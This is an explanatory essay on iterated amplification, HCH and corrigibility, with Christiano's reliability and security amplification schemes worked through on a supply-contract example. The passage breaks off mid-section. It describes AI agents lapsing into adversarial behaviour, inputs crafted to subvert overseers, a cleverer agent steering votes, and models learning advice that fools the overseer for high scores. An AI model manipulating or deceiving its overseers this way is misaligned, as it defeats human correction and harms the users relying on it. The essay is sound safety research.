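# Security amplification and adversarial inputs to human overseers in iterated amplification

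## Iterated amplification and the people inside it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person can do, or even check, unaided. Paul Christiano developed the idea in blog posts, several from 2016 and 2017, and was at OpenAI when he published the first experiments. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) puts these posts in order and adds newer ones. The method starts with a person who answers hard questions by giving parts of them to many copies of an AI assistant. The assistant then learns to give the answers this group gives, the person receives copies of the improved assistant, and the cycle repeats.

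The final system learns what counts as a good answer entirely from the human overseer's judgement, so it also inherits the overseer's weaknesses. In October 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to address rare, random failures, and security amplification to address inputs that mislead a person every time.

### What the method is for

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In Go the rules provide one, and for labelling photographs a person can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as designing a city's transit system. One person cannot weigh all the considerations in such a design, and its results take a decade to observe. Engineers usually fall back on a proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, but a system that optimizes strongly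 for that proxy may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users.

Having the system imitate a person would be safer, but according to Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), an imitator stays within the range of what people can already do. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past that limit by imitating a person who has help.

### Amplification and distillation

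The person is the overseer, H, and the current assistant is X. In amplification, H receives a question, asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of these exchanges writes an answer to the original question. H and the copies of X together are called Amplify(H, X). This system gives better answers than X alone but is slower, because each question now takes many calls to X and some of H's time.

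Distillation removes that cost. The trainers collect questions together with the composite's answers and train X to produce such answers directly. Cotra's outline of the whole scheme comes down to one instruction, repeated:

X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X))

At the start X answers at random, so H answers the questions H can manage alone, and X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then give X the simple parts of a slightly harder question. X learns from the result, and the range of questions it can handle gradually grows. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. A search procedure used a neural network many times to find better moves than the network would have picked by itself, and the network then learned to predict those moves. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas in iterated amplification nothing outside H defines a good answer, and the goal is only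 implicit in how H splits questions and combines X's answers.

In this version, the model imitates the composite. Evan Hubinger (2020) calls this "imitative amplification" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In other versions, the composite scores the model's answers and the model trains to earn high scores.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement accompanying the first experiments, names two things the person must be able to do, which are to break a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and to carry out very small instances of the task. The experiments tested neither ability, because a hand-written procedure took the place of H. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained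 on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The hand-written procedure was used between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of worked examples. These results are decent evidence that the loop can run without becoming unstable, but they are not evidence about whether people can break down messy real problems, as the paper acknowledges.

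### A contract split among copies

Suppose a small company wants to know whether a 40-page supply contract is safe to sign. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case of the same shape, a short question about a hundred-page design document. They would let the overseer look at small parts of the document as needed, and go on splitting until the remaining questions turn on isolated facts. With the contract, the copy of the overseer at the top might ask four questions, and the copies who receive those might ask ten more between them:

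- What will the company have to pay?
  - What do the fees on pages 6 to 8 come to over the full term?
  - Does any clause let the supplier raise them?
- How can the company get out?
  - How much notice must it give?
  - Does the contract renew by itself?
  - What does leaving early cost?
- What does the company owe if something goes wrong?
  - Which losses must it cover under clause 22, on page 31?
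  - Is there an upper limit on that sum?
  - How do the definitions on page 2 explain the word "loss"?
- Is anything missing?
  - What does a contract of this kind usually contain?
  - Which of those items are absent from the table of contents?

That makes fifteen copies. The one who reads page 31 reports that the company must cover all loss to the supplier's customers. The one who reads page 2 reports that "loss" includes lost profits, and a third finds no upper limit anywhere. Each of these answers is unremarkable by itself. The copy who asked for them combines them and sees that one bad delivery could cost the company more than it is worth. The last copy, at the top, has to decide whether that risk is acceptable at the price offered, which depends partly on what the company values. That copy advises against signing until the supplier agrees to a limit.

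In each round of training, the overseer splits a question only once and X answers the pieces, so nobody builds the whole tree. X can answer "What does the company owe if something goes wrong?" because in an earlier round it learned from an overseer who had split similar questions. Training does not preserve the tree's structure, and the finished model may reach its answers quite differently, for example by applying rules of thumb to the problem as a whole. The split does not have to be clever. If the subanswers help even slightly, the composite does better than X alone and X can learn from it.

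### HCH, the ideal limit

If distillation copied perfectly and the rounds went on forever, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in January 2016) defines it using a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also thought it had plenty of problems.

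In the comments under the post, Vaniver pointed out that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the process never ends and no work gets done. Hugh has to answer the questions he finds easy and split only the rest into smaller ones. Another commenter, cousin_it, observed that the definition might have several solutions, some of them weird. In one, the machine returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that unless the chain of questions ends somewhere, the definition picks out a class of solutions, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one.

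The same reader asked what a finite tree could achieve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking per person. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano guessed that it could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people in it could pass each other pointers to material without copying it out. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

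HCH matters for safety because it is the target of training. If a tree of perfect copies would give a bad answer about the contract, a more faithful distillation would only reproduce that answer more closely.

### Corrigibility and the inductive argument

Christiano's case that the final system would be safe rests on a property called corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) credits the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles, and uses the term in a very broad sense. A corrigible agent helps its users find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. For example, a corrigible assistant switches off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer wants it to, and does not choose an action because it would thwart the overseer's attempt to correct it. Corrigibility does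 not depend on skill. A copy who misreads clause 22 in good faith is still corrigible, but one who reads it correctly and keeps quiet about it to get the contract signed no longer is.

The argument has the form of a proof by induction. The overseer is a careful person honestly trying to help, and the first assistant learns to behave as the overseer does, so the chain starts with a corrigible agent. If X is corrigible, then Amplify(H, X) should be too, since it consists of a corrigible person and corrigible helpers. A model that faithfully reproduces the behaviour of a corrigible composite should also be corrigible. If both steps hold in every round of training, the last agent, however capable, is still trying to help and still open to correction. Cotra lists these two steps among the conditions the scheme needs, along with the condition that at least some people can keep getting better results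 by delegating. She describes the conditions as necessary but probably not sufficient.

Iterated amplification is meant to carry corrigibility through the rounds, and not simply the person's values, because values might drift as the groups get larger. An agent with slightly distorted values will tend to build successors with the same distortion, but a corrigible agent that is slightly wrong about what its user wants can still work out that the user would like the error fixed. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble sideways does no lasting harm. The picture also lets him treat failures as discrete events, since a copy is either still trying to help or has stopped. He acknowledged that none of this was formal.

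Yudkowsky doubted that anyone should rely on a property of this kind without being able to write it down and check it. He worried that a system might look corrigible while it was weaker than a person, then behave in an extreme way once it was clever enough to reconsider the principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility learned from supervised reasoning would shape how the system reasoned in the first place, rather than being a principle it could look up and reconsider. Both men were arguing from intuition. More important for the induction, Christiano conceded in the same post that learned corrigible reasoning can itself fail, by chance or on unusual inputs, so it cannot also protect against such failures.

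### Lapses and attacks

The induction breaks if a copy somewhere in the tree stops trying to help and nobody above notices. Sometimes this happens at random, regardless of the question the copy is working on. Christiano's example is that on one day in a million he might be seized by an urge to destroy everything. A tree of 1.1 billion working days would include about 1,100 such days.

An attack works through what the copy reads. Suppose the supplier's lawyer has added a paragraph to page 31 that convinces any copy of the overseer who reads it that the company deserves to be ruined, so the copy reports clause 22 as harmless. The copy was corrigible before it read that page, and it would have stayed corrigible after reading almost any other page.

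Suppose ten copies read page 31 and the company follows the majority. If the copies fail only through random lapses, each has the same small chance of failing whatever the page contains, and the lapses are independent. If that chance is one in a thousand, the chance that six or more fail together is about two in ten million billion. With the lawyer's paragraph on the page, all ten copies fail because they share the weakness it exploits, and the company receives a unanimous opinion that the clause is harmless. Even if the paragraph fools each copy only nine times in ten, independently, six or more will fail 99.8 per cent of the time, so the company would have been slightly better off asking one. Ten different lawyers might do better than ten copies, because a paragraph that persuades one of them might not persuade another.

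Ordinary testing may miss an attack. A company could run a thousand contracts through the tree, find nothing wrong, and still be harmed by a contract whose author searched for a paragraph that would make the tree fail. The useful measure for attacks is therefore how hard it is to find a bad input, and the share of ordinary inputs that cause trouble is a poor guide to that.

The two repairs follow from this difference. Reliability amplification adds copies, who compare proposals and vote. Security amplification has to change what each copy sees. Christiano's candidate method was meta-execution, which splits the work on page 31 into many small steps so that no copy reads the whole page. Distillation can add further faults, because the trained model may learn the group's behaviour imperfectly or react badly to odd inputs that would not have troubled any person in the tree. Neither repair is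 meant to remove these faults.

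## October 2016, errors that compound over many calls

Suppose the copy at the top of the contract tree puts ten questions to ten assistants, and each assistant has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse, in which it stops trying to help. If one lapse spoils the final advice, the advice is sound only when none of the ten lapses, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. The group therefore fails 9.6 per cent of the time, almost ten times as often as a single assistant, even though it may be far more capable than any of its members.

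*The reliability problem in a nutshell* summarizes an argument by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about a program of N components, each with probability p of being right. The whole program is right with probability at most p^N, so a large program needs components that are almost certain to be right. Iterated amplification has a harder version of this problem, because the group from one round becomes a component in the next. The distilled assistant learns the group's mistakes along with its skills, and the next overseer consults ten copies of it. If the original agent fails with probability ε, the chance of failure after k rounds is 1 − (1 − ε)^(10^k).

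| Rounds | Original agent fails 1 time in 100 | Original agent fails 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 63.2% |

A more careful overseer delays the collapse but does not prevent it, since starting with an agent ten thousand times more reliable adds only four rounds.

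The table assumes that lapses are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. The second assumption is pessimistic, since the overseer might notice a bad subanswer and discard it. Christiano considered asking for amplification that would tolerate bad helpers in this way, but he thought designing it was strictly harder than restoring reliability in a separate step. He therefore split the problem in two and called the separate step reliability amplification.

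### What counts as more reliable

Christiano stated the problem in terms of policies, where a policy determines what an agent does on every input. Under a benign policy, roughly, the agent honestly tries to help on every input. The available agent, A, is a policy drawn at random from some distribution. A is ε-close to a benign policy if its distribution is within total variation distance ε of some distribution over only benign policies, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two distributions. Christiano also gave a simpler picture, in which the draw yields an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε.

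The task is to build a new agent, A⁺, that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies of A but has to respond within a time limit, such as a day. Christiano called this statement of the task crude.

In the simpler picture, the draw happens before the agent reads anything. A bad agent is bad on every question, and the next copy gets a fresh draw. But an agent might instead help with every contract except one, on which it always fails. A benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, so no draw of this agent is benign, and its distance from every benign distribution is 1, the maximum, however rarely that contract appears. The definition excludes such agents, and Christiano left them to security amplification. When a reader objected that three identical agents cannot usefully check one another, Christiano agreed that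 the method relies on independence and pointed to this part of the definition.

Christiano hoped to reduce the rate from one lapse in a million days to one in a billion. A tree of 1.1 billion working days would then contain about one lapse on average, and would still be more likely than not to contain at least one. A tree of that size therefore needs either a more reliable vote or some tolerance for an isolated failure.

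### Three agents and a ballot

Christiano's scheme for a single decision is short:

1. Draw three agents, A, B and C, from the available distribution.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each of them propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent marks every proposal it finds acceptable.
5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most marks.

Suppose the three are deciding what to do about the supply contract. A proposes asking the supplier for a limit on losses, B proposes asking the supplier to take out insurance, and C, who has lapsed, proposes signing the contract as it stands. A and B each vote for both sensible proposals and reject C's, while C votes only for its own. The sensible proposals get two votes each and C's gets one, so the company gets one of the sensible proposals. But if A mistakes C's proposal for an honest one and votes for it too, all three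 proposals tie at two votes and C's wins a third of the time. If C fools both A and B, its proposal gets three votes and wins outright.

With ε at 1 per cent, all three agents are aligned 97.03 per cent of the time, and then any winner will do. Two or more are bad 0.03 per cent of the time. Christiano gave those cases up as lost, since two bad agents can vote for each other, but they are rare enough that he could nearly ignore them. In the remaining 2.94 per cent of cases exactly one agent is bad, and these decide whether the scheme is worth running. Write q for the chance that the bad agent's proposal wins when the other two are aligned. The group's total chance of failure is then

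3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³

If the aligned agents cannot tell good proposals from bad, the choice is random, so q is 1/3 and the group fails about 1 per cent of the time, like a single agent. The group fails 0.76 per cent of the time when q is 1/4 and 0.13 per cent when q is 1/30. When q is zero, only the 0.03 per cent remains.

Christiano hoped that the aligned agents would do at least somewhat better than chance at recognizing each other or at recognizing good actions. Any real advantage would be enough in principle, because the vote can be repeated among three groups of three, then among three groups of nine, and so on. A small advantage requires many agents, though. If q is 1/4 at every level, ten levels of voting reduce a 1 per cent failure rate to about 0.06 per cent and use 59,049 agents. The advantage also has to hold at all ten levels, and Christiano had no evidence on how large it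 would be for real people or models. He still added the vote to the code for ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification, where it runs just before the agents consult one another. In the project's notes he then moved the issue from the list of things that will fail to the list of things that need improvement.

### The older theory of redundancy

The expression 3ε² − 2ε³ comes from a much simpler scheme, running a computation three times and taking the majority result. The majority is wrong if exactly two runs fail, with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three do, with probability ε³. At ε = 1 per cent, the majority is wrong about one time in 3,400. Five runs reduce this to about one in 100,000, and seven to about one in three million. Fault-tolerant computing relies on this rapid drop in errors, because a modest number of repeats makes a very long computation dependable. Christiano wanted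 something similar for long deliberations.

The standard result assumes that the component counting the votes never fails. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in 1952, when he asked whether a machine built entirely from unreliable parts could compute reliably. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes his method, which alternates layers of computation with layers of error correction. In each correcting layer, majority gates take the majority of three copies of a result. Von Neumann showed that the method works if every gate, including the majority gates, errs independently with probability below 0.0073. He also saw that it must fail if that probability is 1/6 or more. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller later proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for three-input gates arranged in a tree, where each gate passes its result to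 only one other. Evans and Schulman found the corresponding limits for gates with any odd number of inputs, including a limit of about 0.23 for five inputs.

Sun (2025) gives a compact derivation of the 1/6 in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. Let p be the chance that each of the three inputs is wrong, and η the chance that the voting gate itself flips its output. The output is wrong with probability

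η + (1 − 2η)(3p² − 2p³)

The vote helps only if this is smaller than p. Subtracting p and dividing by (1/2 − p) leaves a quadratic in p that is negative for some p only if η is below 1/6. When η is 10 per cent, the vote improves inputs that are wrong between about 15 and 50 per cent of the time. It makes inputs with lower error rates less reliable, because a circuit cannot be more reliable than its last component.

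The limit of 1/6 therefore applies to the voting gate and does not directly limit how often the voters can fail. In Christiano's scheme a simple program can count the votes, so η for the count is practically zero, and a majority of three improves on a single agent whenever p is below one half. Distillation is the closest thing to a noisy gate, since it follows the vote and adds its own errors. If it introduces an error 1 per cent of the time, a perfectly counted vote among three agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time produces a model that fails 1.03 per cent of the time, which is no better than a single agent. Christiano acknowledged that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits what the scheme can achieve.

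Independence is a harder assumption to defend. *Reasoning about the Reliability*, a paper on safety systems with two separate channels, cites careful experiments in which even differently designed programs did not fail independently. The paper warns that if each channel fails once in a thousand demands, it would be wrong to claim that the pair fails only once in a million. Three draws of one agent have much more in common than two programs by different teams, and the same concern applies to voting among language models' answers.

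### Deliberation is harder to repeat than computation

Two good advisers may recommend different things, unlike two correct runs of an arithmetic program, which give the same number. Christiano gave the example of an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. The answers from three copies will all differ about 97 per cent of the time, so there is usually no majority. If copies with good answers cannot come to agree, the bad answer looks like any other proposal with one supporter, and no voting rule can bring the error below 1 per cent. The scheme needs aligned agents who can accept good proposals other than their own, and approval voting at least lets them record that acceptance.

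A series of decisions creates a further problem. Suppose the company negotiates with the supplier for six weeks. Each of the three agents makes a plan and proposes an opening move that makes sense only as part of that plan. One might concede on price at the start to win a limit on losses in week four. If the group votes for that move, it commits to that agent's plan. If that agent lapses in week three, the other two cannot continue, because they do not know what the concession was for. Voting again at every step does not help, because the votes that matter come after the group has committed.

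Christiano's answer was to require that, for any private plan a single agent could form, the group be able to form a shared plan that serves the same purpose, so that any two agents can carry on without the third. He would also have accepted plans shared by only two agents, provided the third could arbitrate if one of them failed. It isn't obvious that either version is realistic. People write plans down for colleagues, but some of what makes a negotiator or a mathematician effective is hard to write down, and a group limited to plans it can fully share may be less capable than its best member.

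The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. Christiano's extreme case is a distribution that yields a malicious superintelligence with probability ε and a friendly human otherwise. Two humans arguing with a superintelligence will probably reach the conclusion it wants, whatever the voting rule, and he doubted that any scheme could cope with this. A smaller advantage still does damage. Drawing three agents instead of one raises the chance that at least one is bad from 1 per cent to nearly 3 per cent. Even if A and B never accept C's own proposal, C can decide between theirs by voting for one of them. A and B can offset this by favouring the better proposal if C is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer C can choose the proposal with a flaw that neither of them can see. Voting could then expose the company to subtle failures more often than a single adviser would, even if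 it keeps out every openly bad proposal.

Ordinary redundancy uses three times the computation and leaves each run unchanged. Here each agent also has to spend part of its day arguing for its own proposal and criticizing the others, which leaves less time to think about the contract. Christiano did not know whether the group could make up for the loss, so he expected reliability amplification to reduce capability and had to ask whether the two kinds of amplification could make progress together.

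### Alternating the two steps

Ordinary amplification raises capability and lowers reliability, and reliability amplification does the reverse. Suppose one step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ units of capability, while one step of ordinary amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and gains Δ′ units. Christiano's condition for net progress is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

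If a training cycle contains m steps of reliability amplification and n steps of ordinary amplification, capability rises when nΔ′ > mΔ, or equivalently m/n < Δ′/Δ. Changes in the failure rate multiply, so their logarithms add, and the failure rate falls when m log R > n log R′, or m/n > log R′ / log R. Some ratio m/n satisfies both requirements exactly when log R′ / log R < Δ′/Δ, which is Christiano's condition rearranged.

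With R = 100, R′ = 10 and Δ = Δ′ = 1, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 1/2, so the condition holds and any ratio m/n between 1/2 and 1 works. Suppose an agent starts with a failure rate of 1 per cent and each cycle has two steps of reliability amplification followed by three of ordinary amplification. Its failure rate falls to one in a million, then rises to one in a thousand, so after one cycle it has gained one unit of capability and fails a tenth as often. If the steps alternate one for one, the failure rate still falls tenfold each cycle, but capability does not change. If R were only 5, the right side would be 1.43 and no schedule would work.

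When lapses are rare enough that two bad agents almost never end up in the same group, the group fails with probability of about 3qε, so R is about 1/(3q). For R to reach 100, a lone bad agent must win the ballot no more than about once in 300 attempts, which is a strict requirement. Christiano thought the condition as a whole was quite plausible but far from certain. He added that the combined procedure would have to be efficient enough to serve as a training signal.

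The outlook is better if aligned agents always reach the right consensus, because q is then zero. The failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², and R grows as ε shrinks. Suppose it takes two steps of ordinary amplification, each multiplying the failure rate by ten, to recover the capability lost in the vote. The full cycle then leaves a failure rate of 300ε², which is an improvement only if ε was below 1/300. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would rise to 3 per cent, while one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would fall to 0.03 per cent, and by a larger factor in the next cycle. So even under the best assumptions, the first agent has to start with a low enough failure rate, as von Neumann's gates did.

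### When the model learns from a score

How much reliability amplification is needed depends on how the model learns. A model trained to imitate the group copies its bad answers in proportion to how often they occur, so Christiano considered reliability amplification essential for imitation and for methods that mix imitation with reinforcement learning. In pure reinforcement learning, the overseer scores the model's actions, and the model is trained to choose the action with the highest expected score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer makes errors 1 per cent of the time, those errors change each action's expected score by at most 0.01.

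Suppose the right score is 0.9 for advising the company to ask for a limit on losses and 0.1 for advising it to sign at once. In the worst case, the lapsed overseer gives the good advice 0 and the bad advice 1. The expected scores are then 0.891 and 0.109, so the model still learns to give the good advice. Christiano argued that this kind of training has some reliability amplification built in. Lapses can reverse the order of two actions only if their scores were already close.

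The protection is incomplete because no training process finds the best action every time. A small chance of a bad decision remains, and further rounds of amplification can make it grow as before. The protection also depends on the errors being spread across many pieces of bad advice, each of which rarely persuades the overseer. If one piece of bad advice persuades the overseer nine times in ten, its expected score is about 0.91, which is higher than the good advice's score, and the model will learn to give it.

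### Questions that mislead most copies

A reader raised the corresponding problem for voting when Christiano's proposal reappeared online in early 2019. The reader argued that the scheme seems to need agents with a small chance of failure on any input. If an agent is very likely to fail on some question, combining several copies makes failure on that question more likely. The reader then recognized this as the problem Christiano meant security amplification to address.

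If the lawyer's paragraph on page 31 independently fools each copy nine times in ten, a majority of three is wrong 97.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972). Voting lowers the error rate when each copy is wrong less than half the time, but raises it when each is wrong more often than that. Christiano's ballot does no better unless the few copies that aren't fooled can persuade the rest, so voting is reliable only once security amplification has made such pages hard to find.

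An assistant's average failure rate doesn't show whether a vote among copies will make it more reliable. For example, two assistants might each fail on 1 per cent of contracts drawn at random. The first has a 1 per cent chance of failing on every contract, and a majority vote among three copies reduces its failure rate to 0.03 per cent. The second never fails on 89 out of 90 contracts but has a 90 per cent chance of failing on the remaining one, and the same vote raises its failure rate slightly, to 1.08 per cent.

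The same reader also questioned whether the first assistant could exist. If the early agents see only inputs too small to be harmful, and amplification preserves that safety, they should never fail. If some inputs do cause failures, then failures depend on the input, which contradicts the scheme's central assumption. That assumption is easiest to believe about people, who have bad days for reasons unrelated to the contract in front of them. A trained model with fixed parameters can fail on a given question only because of random choices made while it produces an answer, and if the question makes a bad answer likely, it is likely for every copy. The reader suspected that training for good behaviour on every input would make the vote unnecessary if it worked perfectly.

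## October 2016, inputs that reliably mislead a person

Suppose a computer program drafts replies to the supplier and keeps the draft that a human overseer rates highest. The overseer judges nearly every draft sensibly, but would give about one in a million a perfect score for a bad reason, and no honest draft scores quite that high. If the program tries a hundred drafts, it has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding a bad one. If it tries ten million, it will find about ten and send one of them. The overseer's judgement is equally good in both cases, but the larger search finds drafts that the overseer misjudges.

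Christiano expected human judgement to have many such vulnerabilities. His examples were trickery, threats, bugs in the interface that collects the person's judgement, and stranger things like the image in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* that can destroy the mind of a programmer who looks at it. He based this on experience in computer security, where complicated systems usually turn out to have many vulnerabilities.

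A model that learns to imitate the overseer, or to earn the overseer's approval, inherits these weaknesses. Christiano planned to remove them a few at a time, by combining copies of each model into a group that is harder to exploit before the next model learns from it. The models need not become more capable along the way. If the process worked, even a fairly weak agent could safely score the drafts in a very large search. Christiano thought this was one of the most plausible ways to benefit from such searches without ending up with a system that works against its users.

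### Security as the difficulty of an attack

Christiano measured an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly, which roughly means failing to do even approximately what its users want. He admitted that "behaves badly" was slippery and might need a separate definition for each kind of task. Security amplification is the problem of taking an agent A that answers in a second and using copies of it, over the course of a day, to build a significantly more secure agent A⁺.

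Difficulty is not a single number. One attack might take a lot of computation, and another might take little computation but a close knowledge of the overseer. Christiano required only that some reasonable notion of difficulty go up a great deal at each step. He did want it to multiply, though, so that an attack on A⁺ takes, say, twice as long as an attack on A and not just a fixed amount longer. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 hours to find a bad input for the original agent:

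| Steps | Hours needed if each step multiplies them by 100 | Hours needed if each step adds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 10 million | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 1,300 |
| 4 | 100 billion | 1,400 |
| 5 | 10 trillion | 1,500 |

After five steps of adding 100 hours, two equally good attackers working together can find a bad input in 750 hours, less time than one attacker would have needed against the unprotected agent. Reaching ten trillion hours would take about 100 billion steps by adding 100 hours at a time, but only 34 by doubling, and each step involves training a new model. Christiano did not estimate what factor his own method would achieve.

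The starting agent also has to be fairly secure. Christiano thought that if random inputs often make it fail, security amplification probably cannot make it secure. He thought people were secure enough to start from, since other people cannot reliably exploit a careful person.

In early 2018 he suggested testing this directly in *Universality and security amplification*, the post in which he also tried to define difficulty through a formal measure of a question's complexity. He estimated that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year. He guessed that if they aimed even slightly at the overseer's weak points, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would. A small team could therefore check the equivalent of about 100 million random questions. He would have been surprised if the team found an attack on a careful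 overseer.

### Reading a contract through references

The ballot improves only reliability, but Christiano expected meta-execution to increase both capability and security. Its workers, copies of the starting agent, exchange messages that contain text and references. A reference stands for another message or another worker, and a worker can see the reference without seeing what it stands for. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organization Ought, illustrates this with arithmetic. One worker asks for the product of 300 and 5,019 and marks both numbers as references, so the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That worker can open #1 and find 300, or pass it on unopened in a new question, such as whether #1 equals 1. References also let a worker handle things too big to read, such as a list with a million entries.

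A worker can do only a few things: open a reference, create a new worker, send a worker a message and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. For the supply contract, the work might go like this:

1. The first worker sees "Should the company sign #1?" and asks a second worker what the company would owe under #1 if something went wrong.
2. The second worker opens #1 and sees "a document with the list of pages #2". It asks others to find the parts of #2 that deal with losses, and they send back a reference to clause 22.
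3. A third worker opens clause 22 and sees "a sentence with the list of words #3". Further workers each open one word and answer questions about it. From their answers the third worker builds the message "#4 must cover #5".
4. Other workers establish that #4 is the company, that #5 includes lost profits, and that nothing in #2 sets a limit on #5.
5. The first worker learns that the company could owe more than it is worth, and advises against signing.

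The lawyer's paragraph is treated the same way. After a few steps it might have the form "#6 deserves #7 because of #8". A worker who has to decide whether that sentence changes what the company owes can answer no without opening #6, #7 or #8. If the paragraph works only on someone who reads it from beginning to end, it has no effect here, because no worker reads all of it.

The group's understanding of the contract is spread over a tree of workers and messages, and no worker holds the whole contract or the whole line of reasoning about it. A worker who has seen a word represents that word, and a worker who knows whom to ask about the words in a clause represents the clause. The system never changes anything already in the tree. When a worker answers a question, the system keeps the earlier version of the worker and adds a copy that remembers the exchange. A question that harms a worker therefore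 leaves the earlier version intact, although the harmed copy's reply can still do damage.

Christiano also limited the total work. The first worker might start with a budget of a billion operations, where opening a reference or sending a message uses one. A worker who asks a question passes along part of the budget and gets back whatever the recipient doesn't use. A worker with nothing left has to reply immediately, even if only to report that the budget ran out. The group's final answer also comes out in small pieces. To turn it into text, the system asks for the first character and then for the rest of the string, and it can reduce each question to ones that a worker answers with yes or no.

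The workers who open single words see fragments that the lawyer chose, while everyone else sees messages that other workers wrote. Those messages depend on the contract, which the lawyer controls, and on the care of the workers, who try not to write anything that a copy of themselves might handle badly. To make the group fail, the lawyer has to find a contract that leads careful workers to write the harmful message themselves, and any gain in security comes from this extra work.

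Christiano could not calculate how much extra work that would be. His largest doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all while the workers kept trying to help, and he later added a note that it cannot on its own. Even if it did work, he expected it to be hard to tell whether it had made the group more secure. He proposed looking for either a convincing argument that meta-execution improves security or an obstruction, meaning a kind of vulnerability that does not become significantly harder to exploit after a step of amplification. He then examined three candidate obstructions.

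### A magic phrase

Suppose a worker fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, the worker fails if it even thinks of them. If it reads the phrase one letter at a time, it might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest, and fail.

A capable enough group might eventually discover the phrase and filter it out. Christiano did not accept this as a solution, because security amplification has to protect weak agents from cleverer attackers, who may know phrases the agents would never discover. It therefore has to work even when no one in the group knows about the danger.

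Meta-execution gives some protection of this kind. If the contract contains the sentence "The manager is not playing solitaire", the workers first represent it as a list of characters, then as a list of words, and then as the statement that #1 has property #2. Here #2 stands for "does not have property #3", and #3 stands for "is currently doing #4". The group can work with the meaning of the sentence even though no member has seen the three words together.

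But the workers also write messages, and the lawyer could describe a situation for which "not playing solitaire" is the obvious summary. Christiano proposed having the workers choose their words partly at random. If a worker always picks the same wording, a lawyer with a copy of the worker can learn that wording and design the contract around it. The lawyer cannot plan for a random choice in this way. If the attack needs two workers each to choose one particular wording out of 50, it succeeds once in 2,500 attempts. The phrase then causes failures only rarely, and a vote can make them rarer still.

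This works only if the phrase remains rare over the whole computation. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-million chance of containing it, and one failed worker spoils the advice. A computation with 10,000 messages fails about 1 per cent of the time, and a vote among three of them can improve on that. A computation with a million messages fails 63 per cent of the time, which is too often for a vote to help. So as the computation grows, the phrase has to be rarer or the group more tolerant of a failed worker. Christiano noted that the phrase is more likely to appear by accident in a long computation, and he relied on reliability amplification to reduce that risk.

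The phrase also has to be unusual. If a worker fails on reading the words "one more", no choice of wording will keep that phrase out of a long discussion, and Christiano would have said that such a worker was not secure enough to start with.

Christiano said the work can be spread over several rounds, in reply to the concern that handling every word separately would be extremely slow. In one round, the group splits sentences into words, and a model learns to handle sentences as that group did. In a later round, the group can split a long message into sentences and give each whole sentence to that model.

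### An argument that persuades too well

The magic phrase depends on its exact wording, so the workers can make it safe by rephrasing it without losing its meaning. But an argument persuades through what it claims, so it can still persuade after the workers rephrase it, and at some point one of them has to judge whether it is right.

Christiano assumed that the starting agent judges arguments made by people well, meaning that hearing them makes its beliefs more accurate. He worried that some arguments from more powerful intelligences might convince the agent without being good evidence for their conclusions. In the extreme case, there might be an argument that could convince it of almost anything.

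He proposed applying meta-execution to the judging as well. Suppose the supplier argues that clause 22 makes the company pay for loss and the company's insurance covers loss, so the insurance will pay whatever clause 22 costs. Someone reading this quickly may well be convinced. Under meta-execution, a worker sees the question "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" and can ask whether the two premises use their shared term in the same sense. Another worker compares the definitions and finds that the contract counts lost profits as loss but the insurance policy does not, and neither worker has to be exposed to the persuasive effect of the whole argument.

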